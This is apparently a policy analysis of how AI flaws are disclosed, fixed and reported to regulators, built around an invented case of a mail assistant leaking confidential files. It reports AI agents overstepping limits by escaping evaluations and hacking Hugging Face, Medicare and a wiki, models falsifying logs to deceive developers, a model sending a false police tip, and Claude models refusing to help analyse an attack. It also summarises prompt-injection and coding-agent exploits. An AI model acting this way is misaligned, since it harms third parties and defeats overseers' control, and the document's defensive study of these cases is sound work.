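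The phishing argument depends on the model lacking information, so the evaluator can check whether the model had what it needed to act correctly. In the nine test violations, the mail assistant's model had received both the company's instructions and the confidential marking, so the evaluator should report the violations to the developer. The company also needs to know about them, because it controls the permissions.

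### Proposals for disclosing AI flaws

A vendor can reject a report about its own model, and may be the only party able to check it. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) propose a way to appeal a rejection. Each vendor would publish an extended model card stating what the system is for, how well it should perform and which problems the vendor does not intend to fix. Any unexpected behaviour outside that stated intent and scope would count as a flaw.

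The finder submits sample inputs and outputs and explains how they violate the card. The vendor can reply that the samples don't support the claim, that the behaviour is out of scope, or that the samples are unrepresentative. If the finder disagrees, an independent panel decides. The panel can examine confidential data that the vendor would not show the finder, which would help when the vendor claims its own figures refute the report.

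The vendor writes the card, which is an obvious weakness. One of the paper's example scope statements declares that a model has no protections and that prompt injections are out of scope. To limit the vendor's control, Cattell and colleagues propose bringing a use into scope once enough customers have adopted it, but they don't set the threshold. Sending mail would probably meet any reasonable threshold, but an unusual combination of tools might not.

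*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the position of people who find flaws and how their reports are passed on. It proposes a standard report, which FLARE-AI has since turned into a working form, and legal protection for researchers. Longpre and Appel explain that terms of service may ban "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which a company's lawyers could interpret as covering ordinary tests. Developers should therefore commit not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke their published testing rules.

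A promise not to sue binds only the company that makes it. Someone who tests another firm's mail assistant also needs that firm's permission, and a developer cannot waive the rights of people whose files the assistant opens. The promise also doesn't prevent the developer from closing the researcher's account. OpenAI disabled its account bans for UK AISI's testers in 2025, but an independent researcher without such an arrangement could lose access during a test.

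Longpre and Appel also want bounties, which are payments for reported flaws, to cover safety as well as security. They propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to the developers, hosting services, app makers and agencies it concerns. The center would also set embargoes for sensitive flaws and handle requests to extend them. In Majumdar and colleagues' version, recipients subscribe to tags. Meta, for example, might receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3".

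For the mail assistant, a report tagged only by model would reach the developer but not the exposed companies. The centre would also need tags for tools and permissions, so that a deployer could subscribe to "can send mail without approval". It would hold a central store of unfixed flaws, which FLARE-AI avoids. Majumdar and colleagues themselves warn that security practices may not transfer fully to systems that behave probabilistically.

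### Which reports developers accept

Developers accept reports about agents, but the known cases nearly all involve an attacker. According to SecurityWeek, the security company Zenity told OpenAI on 4 June 2026 about a flaw that let outsiders direct an agent by email. OpenAI accepted the report within a day and had fixed the flaw by 8 June. Anthropic has paid bounties for flaws in its coding agent, and Google has published an advisory about a similar problem in its own.

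Developers' bounty and disclosure policies may not cover this kind of behaviour. Cattell and colleagues note that in 2024 Microsoft's bounty excluded prompt injection unless it gave access to another user's privileged information. Longpre and Appel found that bounties covering AI systems often accept only security flaws. In July 2026, two researchers at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, said that a weakness they had found in coding agents fell outside both Anthropic's and OpenAI's security disclosure policies.

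The accidental mail leak involves no attacker, so the evaluator shouldn't count on a bounty programme to accept it. Because the company is a paying customer, the evaluator can send the report to its account contact at the developer and copy the security team. Before sending it, they should read the developer's current policy and ask in writing whether the report is in scope, whether the legal protection covers the tests already done, and whether taking a bounty would restrict publication.

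### Embargoes and identifiers

Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw and users 30 days to install the fix. The 30 days begin when the vendor releases the fix, so a patch on day 47 leads to publication of the technical details on day 77. A vendor that needs slightly longer can ask for up to 14 extra days, but only if it commits to a fix within that time, and Project Zero then publishes by day 120. Without a fix or an extension, Project Zero publishes on day 90. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor has seven days instead of 90. If a vendor says it will not fix the flaw, Project Zero publishes the details and its assessment of the vendor's response.

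The deadline exists because, when vendors chose the disclosure date, many fixes took more than six months and some never came. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 reported vulnerabilities within the deadline, and Google had granted exceptions in only ten cases. These figures come from Google Project Zero itself, and they don't show what the same vendors would have done without a deadline. The policy does apply to Google's own products. Five of the six reports that Project Zero listed as overdue on 3 November 2026 concerned Android or Google's Pixel devices.

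In 2023, researchers who had found a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days. If a tool-dependent flaw is already harming people, the seven-day rule is a better guide to how soon to warn exposed customers. The evaluator can still give the developer 90 days before publishing the details.

A CVE number lets a security team check whether two notices describe the same problem. The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit, which leaves out accidental leaks. Hosted services have also rarely received CVE numbers, partly because customers cannot see which version they are using. Cattell and colleagues counted only two CVEs for machine-learning systems in 2024, and suggested a parallel register called Common Flaws and Exposures.

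Coding agents fit the existing system better because their harnesses are ordinary software with version numbers. Anthropic, for example, assigned CVE-2026-54316 to a flaw in its coding agent. A CVE number covers a particular flaw in particular products. For kinds of mistake, security teams use a separate catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration, which helps when several products share the same one. The mail assistant's leak probably won't get an official number, so the evaluator should give the report its own reference and ask everyone to use it.

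### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A programmer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, but fixing a model may mean retraining it, changing its design or narrowing its purpose, and any of these can affect behaviour that was fine before. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic suspend its Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported the company's view that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safety training. The security specialist Katie Moussouris said any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

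This is a reason to treat limiting the harm and correcting the model as separate tasks. The company can withdraw the send tool, limit it to internal addresses or have the harness hold any message that contains a marked file. These measures restrict specific actions precisely, even though the correction to the model is imprecise. Software vendors use similar measures while they work on a patch. Asking an employee to approve every message is weaker protection, because people who see hundreds of prompts start to approve them without reading carefully.

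Confirming the repair is also harder, because a corrected model may still fail occasionally. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that ChatGPT Agent scored 95% against one kind of instruction hidden in web pages. If the other 5% are successful attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 14 attempts. The developer and evaluator should therefore agree on a maximum failure rate and a number of runs before the repair starts. Otherwise the developer can stop testing as soon as the result looks good.

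Even a confirmed fix may disappear in the next version, because retraining can bring the old behaviour back. Cattell and colleagues propose that vendors keep the data from each accepted report and repeat the test periodically. They also propose adding the reported examples to the vendor's training data, but a model trained on the evaluator's 200 tasks may pass those tasks and still leak files in others. The evaluator should therefore withhold some tasks, such as the 200 that the colleague wrote for the replication.

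Software has a milder version of this problem. Project Zero's researchers have seen several initial patches that were incomplete or introduced another vulnerability, which is one reason they offer to check fixes before release.

The last difference is that the same action may be wrong in one place and right in another. Sending a price list to a customer is a leak for the invented company and a routine task for its competitor. A developer that trained the model never to send price lists would break the competitor's product. Hugging Face had a similar problem after OpenAI's agents attacked it. According to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), the company asked Claude models to help analyse the attack, but they refused because their safeguards did not distinguish studying an attack from launching one, so Hugging Face used a Chinese model instead.

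The report should therefore define the flaw as disobeying the instruction about marked files. The evaluator should also test the corrected model on tasks where sending a file is right. If the model refuses many of these tasks, the fix has introduced a new fault.

### ChatGPT Agent, 2025

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and other software on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities. CAISI first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker, but then found that they became dangerous when combined with a hijacking of the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

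CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. This was easier than most repairs because OpenAI had trained the model and built the harness, and it also ran the service, so the report didn't have to pass between companies. It also helped that CAISI already had contacts at OpenAI and had received early access, and that part of the attack relied on ordinary software flaws, which engineers know how to patch.

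Blocking one step is enough to stop a chain of attacks, so the repair doesn't show that the agent became harder to hijack. OpenAI gives the success rate before the fix but not after it. Customers would have learned much more from the result of the same test on the repaired product than from the speed of the fix.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI that summer is a better example of how to confirm a repair, because the people who found the problems also checked the fixes. From May until August, UK AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round, UK AISI tested them again, and the two teams met roughly every week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to changes in the product, policy enforcement and classifier training. By the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the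 whole system, and its attempts set off many alarms. This account also comes from OpenAI.

Another OpenAI flaw, in the Deep Research agent, could have let attackers extract Gmail data. It threatened users who had linked their Gmail accounts to ChatGPT, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025). A test without a linked account therefore could not have shown the data being extracted. OpenAI had already fixed the flaw when the security company Radware's findings became public in September 2025.

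### Novee's reports on coding agents, 2026

Elad Meged, an engineer at the security company Novee, reported several flaws in the default set-up that runs Anthropic's coding agent automatically on shared code. Anthropic patched each flaw and paid a bounty for it. But from each patch Meged could see where Anthropic had moved the boundary between safe and unsafe actions, and so where to look next. He told Help Net Security that in the last round he could still recover secrets by a route that had survived all the earlier fixes.

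Each patch fixed the bypass Meged had reported, but he says the underlying fault is in the harness, where one step approves an action and a later step relies on that approval without checking whether it still holds. He argues that paying for one bypass at a time lets a vendor treat each one as resolved while their shared cause remains. His company builds agents for security testing, so he has an interest in the problem looking large, but the series of patches and payments supports his account.

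Meged found related weaknesses in Google's and OpenAI's coding agents. Google gave its advisory the maximum severity score of 10 and described its repair as an update to its "trust model". Meged prefers that description because it refers to the structural problem. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic issued several patches before it assigned a CVE number. Organisations with similar default settings may have had the same exposure.

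After the second related finding, a finder should send the vendor a separate report on the pattern, with its own deadline. Otherwise the embargo on each small flaw can end with a truthful notice that the vendor has fixed it, while customers remain exposed to the next flaw. Attackers also study patches, and they can learn from a series of narrow fixes as Meged did.

### The AI Now Institute's report, July 2026

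On 8 July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute published an attack on Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone who asked either agent to check outside code for security problems could end up running an attacker's program if the agent was in a mode that let it approve its own commands. The Hacker News' *Friendly Fire* (2026) lists four releases of Claude Code among the versions the researchers tested, all with standard installations.

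Both companies' policies excluded the finding, so Khlaaf and Milanov had no agreed process to follow. They contacted both firms anyway and offered to help verify the result, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. This was the right choice, because a policy's scope determines what a company will process or pay for, but the company may still be able to protect its customers from a problem outside that scope.

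The AI Now Institute says nobody can fix the weakness in the model itself, because current models cannot reliably distinguish instructions from the data they read. It advises against any agent that reads untrusted material and can also run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. If that is correct, an embargo that waits for a corrected model could last indefinitely, and deployers need the report most.

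Eljan Mahammadli of the AI company Polygraf agrees that training cannot remove the problem but rejects the broader conclusion that agents are unfit for defensive work. He told Infosecurity Magazine that the danger comes from combining untrusted data, the power to run commands and a sensitive environment in one process, with only a classifier as protection. Deployers can separate these three elements. The disagreement is less important for disclosure because, on either view, a deployer can act at once by removing one of them.

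OpenAI takes a more gradual approach to its own browser agent. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that looks for new exploits so that the company can patch them before criminals use them. This may well reduce successful attacks, but customers should not assume that any single patch solves the problem.

### A schedule for the mail assistant

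The dates below are invented. The evaluator proposes them in the first message to the developer, because dates are much easier to agree on before a dispute.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 25 November 2026 | The company finds the 38 leaks and switches off the send tool |
| Monday 30 November | The evaluator sends the developer the report, the test tasks and the proposed dates |
| Thursday 3 December | The developer acknowledges the report and names a contact |
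| Monday 7 December | The developer has tried to reproduce the leak and privately warns customers that give the model both tools |
| Monday 14 December | The company restores the send tool, and its harness now holds any message containing material from a marked file |
| Monday 1 February 2027 | The developer supplies a corrected version for testing |
| Monday 22 February | If the version passes, the developer releases it to all customers |
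| Sunday 28 February | Day 90: if there is no fix, the evaluator publishes the details |
| Wednesday 24 March | If the release took place on 22 February, the evaluator publishes the details 30 days later |

The warning to customers on 7 December matters most, because other companies may be leaking files every day. It can be a short notice that the model sometimes sends confidential files to outsiders when it has both a search tool and a send tool, with advice to remove the send tool or hold files marked confidential. If the developer has not replied by then, the evaluator asks CERT/CC for help. If the developer refuses to warn anyone, the embargo protects nobody, so the evaluator should publish the warning without the test tasks.

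The 30 days after the release are useful even for a hosted model. Customers have nothing to install, but some will have built their products around the old version and will need time to test the new one with their own tools.

### How many clean runs show a fix

The old version broke the rule in 9 of 200 runs. If the corrected version's true rate were still 4.5%, the chance of 65 clean runs would be about 5%. That is reasonable evidence of some improvement, but the company also needs to know how many leaks could remain. The table gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate when every run is clean, and how many leaks that would mean for a company with 200 such tasks a day.

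| Clean runs, no violations | True rate could still be | Leaks this would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 4.5% | 9 a day |
| 200 | 1.5% | 3 a day |
| 600 | 0.5% | 1 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 in five working days |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 1 in a working year of 250 days |

Repeating the original test is therefore far too little. The evaluator and the developer agree on 3,000 runs. If all of them are clean, they can claim "fewer than one leak in 1,000 tasks of this kind". If one leak appears, the same claim needs about 4,750 runs in total, and they should decide in advance whether to allow the extra runs. No reasonable amount of testing could show that the leak will never happen, so the harness rule stays in place after the fix.

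The 3,000 runs have to use different tasks. The evaluator can start by rerunning the nine tasks that failed before, 20 times each. The old version leaked in 63 of 180 such runs, so an unsuccessful repair would show up quickly. The evaluator can then run the colleague's 200 unseen tasks, because the developer cannot have trained on them.

Ordinary work can supply the rest. From 1 February the company runs the corrected version with its new harness rule in place, which records every message it holds. At 200 tasks a day, it completes 3,000 in 15 working days, just before the planned release. A held message counts as a violation even though it never left the company. The rule will catch an attached file more reliably than a price copied into the message text, so an employee should also read a sample of the sent messages.

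The evaluator also counts how often the model used its tools and how often it refused to send a file it should have sent, because a model that has stopped sending attachments would pass all 3,000 runs.

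## Reporting to regulators and governments

While an evaluator and a developer work on a fix, one of them may be legally required to report the behaviour to a government. An embargo is a private agreement and doesn't suspend a legal deadline, so both sides should check the law before they agree on dates. Most latent behaviours don't have to be reported, because the main laws require a report only after serious harm.

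California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) already requires such reports. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 with shorter reporting deadlines. They define an incident in essentially the same way as SB 53, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The EU has separate reporting duties for general-purpose models, high-risk AI systems and software products.

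| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does a behaviour seen only in testing count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, the police or another suitable authority | Only some deception of the developer |
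| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same | 72 hours | State authorities | As in California |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Disputed |
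| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority | Only in tests under real-world conditions |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (reporting since 11 September 2026) | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | A warning in 24 hours, a fuller notice in 72, a final report later | The national incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | No |

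Under SB 53, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The Act's high-risk systems include those that help decide whom to hire or who gets credit. Duties for these systems begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, after an amendment that National Law Review reported in July 2026.

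US federal law has no equivalent. Listed companies must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to publish it unless there is a data breach, harm to consumers, an effect on investors or a special rule for the industry.

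### Which behaviours SB 53 leaves out

Three of the four types of critical safety incident defined in SB 53 require actual harm: a death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights; a death or injury after a loss of control; and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Legislators deliberately narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm, through an amendment listed in an official California State Assembly analysis.

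The fourth definition covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It doesn't require harm to have occurred, but the deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. A latent behaviour can become reportable in California only under this definition.

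The exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception, because "this behavior" refers to the deception. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can find software flaws, and the model falsifies its logs to hide a forbidden action. The exclusion doesn't apply, because the developer designed the test to measure that skill.

| What the developer finds | Must it report to California? |
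|---|---|
| In a test built to provoke deception, a model falsifies its logs | No |
| In a test of something else, a model falsifies its logs | Only if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model openly breaks into another company's server | No, unless someone is hurt or the damage is catastrophic |
| A model deceives the company that deployed it, but not its developer | No, unless someone is hurt or the damage is catastrophic |
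| A model below the computing threshold does any of these | No, although the law encourages a report |

The exclusion avoids discouraging tests for deception, but it depends on the purpose of the test, not how realistic the configuration was. If a model with ordinary coding tools falsifies its logs in 30% of runs in a test for deception, the developer does not have to file an incident report with the state, even though customers may be running the same model with the same tools.

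A developer could also run a broad safety test and later describe it as one designed to elicit deception. A dated test plan would show whether that was true.

The requirement of catastrophic risk rules out most of the remaining cases. For example, a coding model that hides a failed software test from its developer is being deceptive, but few people would expect the deception to cause 50 deaths.

Fischer and Presta describe the 24-hour rule as covering any accident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But under the statute, the rule applies only to events that qualify as critical safety incidents, so it will matter mostly when people have already been harmed and more harm may follow.

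The report can be very short. California's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the event involved internal use of the model. A developer could provide all of this without mentioning which tools the model had, but it should still attach the configuration.

Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) risk a penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

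The state may learn of some latent behaviours more slowly, through summaries of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must send these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. Their published safety frameworks must explain how they assess models that get around oversight, so a summary could describe a deception that an incident report would leave out. The summary would probably not contain enough detail for anyone to reproduce the behaviour.

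### The European definition and the research exemption

Under the AI Act, an AI system's malfunction is a serious incident only if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

A model that deceives its developer without further consequences therefore falls outside the definition. But the EU's threshold for harm is far lower than California's threshold of catastrophic risk. One person's serious illness could meet it, and arguably a leak of personal data could too, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

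A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models replaces "without undue delay" with fixed limits. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other kinds of serious harm. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

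It is disputed whether these duties apply to a model in testing. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests under real-world conditions. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but will if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

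On that reading, a developer can observe a dangerous behaviour hundreds of times in a sealed environment without having to file an incident report with the AI Office, though the same behaviour can become reportable if someone misconfigures the network.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the first major test of the European rules. OpenAI's technical report places the attack on 11–13 July, while Hardwareluxx dates its start to an OpenAI evaluation on 9 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably caused the breach, and it told the public before the end of the month.

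OpenAI had already told the European Commission by then. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes an official saying that both companies had informed the Commission before their incidents became public. If the code's five-day limit applied, OpenAI had until 25 July to report, counting from the day it identified its agents. The official didn't say when OpenAI informed the Commission, so the statement alone doesn't show whether OpenAI met that deadline.

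The week between the attack and OpenAI's discovery doesn't count towards that limit. A company that monitors its agents badly therefore gets longer to report than one that notices an incident at once. This is a practical problem. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

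#### The Commission's response

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a report by Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, had not verified this account. Fischer and Presta write that the Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, but both claims need qualifying. The Euronews account doesn't mean that the Office found OpenAI's incident report defective.

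The Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, about three weeks after the attack. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent developers its first requests later that month, under the title "Simple request for information". The Office asked providers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. On 9 October, the European Commission convened its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

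On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe and which models were involved. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission should also ask for the models' configurations.

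OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026, or possibly January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of early December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or a breach of the Act.

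If the replies are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. A test with the same tools and harness could be much more informative than more documents. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

#### Whether OpenAI had to report

The first dispute is about harm. Fischer and Presta point out that the attack killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and arguably caused no serious harm to property or fundamental rights. It may therefore not have been a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding. OpenAI has signed the code of practice, which sets a deadline for reporting such breaches, so it would struggle to argue that it had no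 reason to expect a duty to report.

The second dispute is over whether the research exemption applies. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation, which supports applying it, but the agents entered the production systems of a company that had not agreed to take part. The official's reading makes practical sense because people outside the test need protection. But the exemption contains no wording about escapes, and a court could decide that the Commission has gone beyond the text.

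The Commission may not need to win either argument about reporting, because Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce risks, including those from developing a model. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That case doesn't depend on whether the attack was a serious incident, although OpenAI could still invoke the research exemption.

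OpenAI has also reported an incident that seems to have had milder consequences. Four researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a notice board between 11 May and 2 July. They counted 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages and attributed them to 3,103 agents. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but declined to say when. He stressed that such reports must be accurate. Filing a report may be prudent even when it is unclear whether one is required, because a company that doesn't file has to defend its own reading of the definition later.

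California's law is less likely to cover the Hugging Face attack. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met its definition. The attack hurt nobody and the reported damage was far below a billion dollars, so it could qualify only under the deception clause. That clause excludes tests of deception, but the exclusion probably doesn't help OpenAI, which designed the evaluation to test skill at exploiting vulnerabilities. The state would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI with false tool outputs in order to subvert its controls, and that the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

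US states have instead asked for information after an incident. Dempsey reports in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI on 3 August to preserve its records, and that Alabama demanded documents on 20 August. California's attorney general announced an investigation in early September and issued a subpoena on 30 September. Investigators can obtain far more information than a four-item form provides, but an investigation starts only once somebody has made the incident public.

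### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed further incidents, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Hoefer reports that at its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process through which developers could report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

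No statute appears to support the claim that companies must report such breakouts. Fischer and Presta, writing six weeks later, still found no federal law that clearly requires it. The federal guidance of October 2026 is voluntary, and so is the White House accord on controls and audits that six companies signed in September.

The demand may still be effective, because few companies will want to defy a government that made Anthropic suspend a model in June. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive practices, which could include concealing a known danger while advertising a product as safe.

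California could give federal guidance some of the legal force it lacks. SB 53 allows the state to designate federal guidance as a substitute for its own reporting rules if the guidance is at least substantially equivalent. Developers could then choose to follow the guidance instead, and any that chose it but failed to follow it would break California law. The federal process would first need a definition and a deadline that California could compare with its own.

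Michael will have to decide which event "immediately" is measured from. In a case that Anthropic disclosed in October, one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The notice came fairly soon after detection but more than two months after the tip, and the police complained about the delay. A federal rule should require companies to report both the date of the incident and the date they detected it, because the time from incident to detection shows how well a company monitors its models, and the time from detection to notice shows how promptly it reports.

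The process should also name a contact and accept incomplete reports. When OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, it waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised for sharing no findings until it had finished its internal investigation. A short first report, followed by corrections, would have served Australia better, and SB 53 already lets developers amend their reports.

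### GovAI's proposal to include near-misses

According to Hoefer, GovAI, a think tank that studies AI governance, recommends that reporting rules also cover near-misses and encourage candid, early reports. The main argument for this is based on how current laws define the incidents that must be reported. Suppose agents at three developers each try to leave a test environment, and staff stop all three in time. Under SB 53, none of the developers would normally have to report this to California, so the state would not learn that the same thing had nearly happened three times.

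The main objection to reporting near-misses is liability. Few people could sue over a near-miss itself, but if the same behaviour later harms someone, the old report becomes evidence against the company. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to write less down, which would leave both its own engineers and the regulator with less information.

The size of this risk is unclear. Fischer and Presta argue that companies are not responsible for most breakouts, because the main US law against hacking requires proof that someone intended the unauthorised access. But the 15 attorneys general told OpenAI that it may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, which don't require that proof.

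Legislators could protect the near-miss report itself from use in court while leaving the logs and other records available as evidence. A victim could still prove what happened, and the company would lose less by being frank. But a company might put damaging admissions in the report to shield them. The protection should therefore end when a company conceals an actual incident or fails to fix a danger it reported.

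Confidentiality is easier to arrange. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and requires the state to publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027. Rivals and journalists can't request the reports themselves, but the attorney general, who enforces the act, may pass them to other parts of government. This is a reasonable approach to near-misses, although anonymised totals won't warn anyone about a particular combination of model and tools. When a near-miss involves tools that customers already use, the developer should warn those customers separately.

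The worry about overload is justified if every run counts as a report. Dempsey mentions one account of tens of thousands of incidents. According to Hardwareluxx, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 evaluation runs to find its first three break-ins. The invented mail assistant broke its rule 4.5% of the time. If near-misses had occurred at that rate in Anthropic's runs, it would have had more than 6,300 to report.

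Developers would do better to file one report for each behaviour in each configuration, stating how many runs it appeared in. The 6,300 cases might then become a few dozen reports. Developers could send most of these in a quarterly batch, and report immediately only if the public is already using the configuration or the behaviour could cause severe harm. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already permits voluntary reports of near-misses, and regulators could use these to learn how many reports they can handle before making any such reporting compulsory.

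GovAI's proposal seems right for near-misses in which an agent crossed or nearly crossed the boundary of a test. It is much less convincing as a rule for every bad answer in a safety test, because developers provoke those deliberately and in large numbers.

### The mail assistant before and after a record leaks

Suppose the invented company is in the EU, and the model's developer is large enough to be covered by all the laws on frontier models and has signed the code of practice. The table compares the nine test violations with two versions of the live leak. In the first version, all 38 files contain only prices and other commercial information. In the second, one file lists the names and home addresses of 400 customers.

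| Duty | Test violations only | Commercial files leak | Customer records leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 (developer) | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 55 (developer) | No | No, unless the losses amount to serious harm to property | Possibly, as a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No, because the assistant is not a high-risk system | No | No |
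| Cyber Resilience Act | No, because the company does not sell the assistant | No | No |
| EU data protection law (company) | No | No | Yes, unless the leak is unlikely to put the customers at risk |

The American laws treat the three cases alike. Because the model deceives and injures nobody, the developer would not have to report either a 4.5% failure rate or 38 real leaks to California.

In Europe, if a leak includes even one file of personal records, the company normally has 72 hours from recognising it to tell its data protection authority. The company found the leaks on Wednesday 25 November, so if it recognised the customer list that day, the report is due by Saturday 28 November. The evaluator was going to write to the developer on Monday 30 November, so the company has to notify the authority first, with whatever it knows, and can add the test results later. Any embargo it agrees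 with the developer should expressly allow this.

If the leak counts as a serious incident under Article 55, the developer's reporting period starts when it learns that its model was involved. The report arrives on 30 November, so the code's 15-day limit ends on 15 December. The developer's lawyers may well conclude that a leak of 400 addresses is not a serious incident. In that case, the developer should record their reasoning and consider reporting voluntarily, especially if other customers have found the same leak.

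The answers would change if the company sold the assistant as a software product. If an attacker then used hidden instructions in a message to make it send out files, the Cyber Resilience Act might require the company to give a first warning within 24 hours. The rule on exploited vulnerabilities wouldn't apply to the accidental leak, because no attacker was involved, but the leak might still qualify as a severe security incident.

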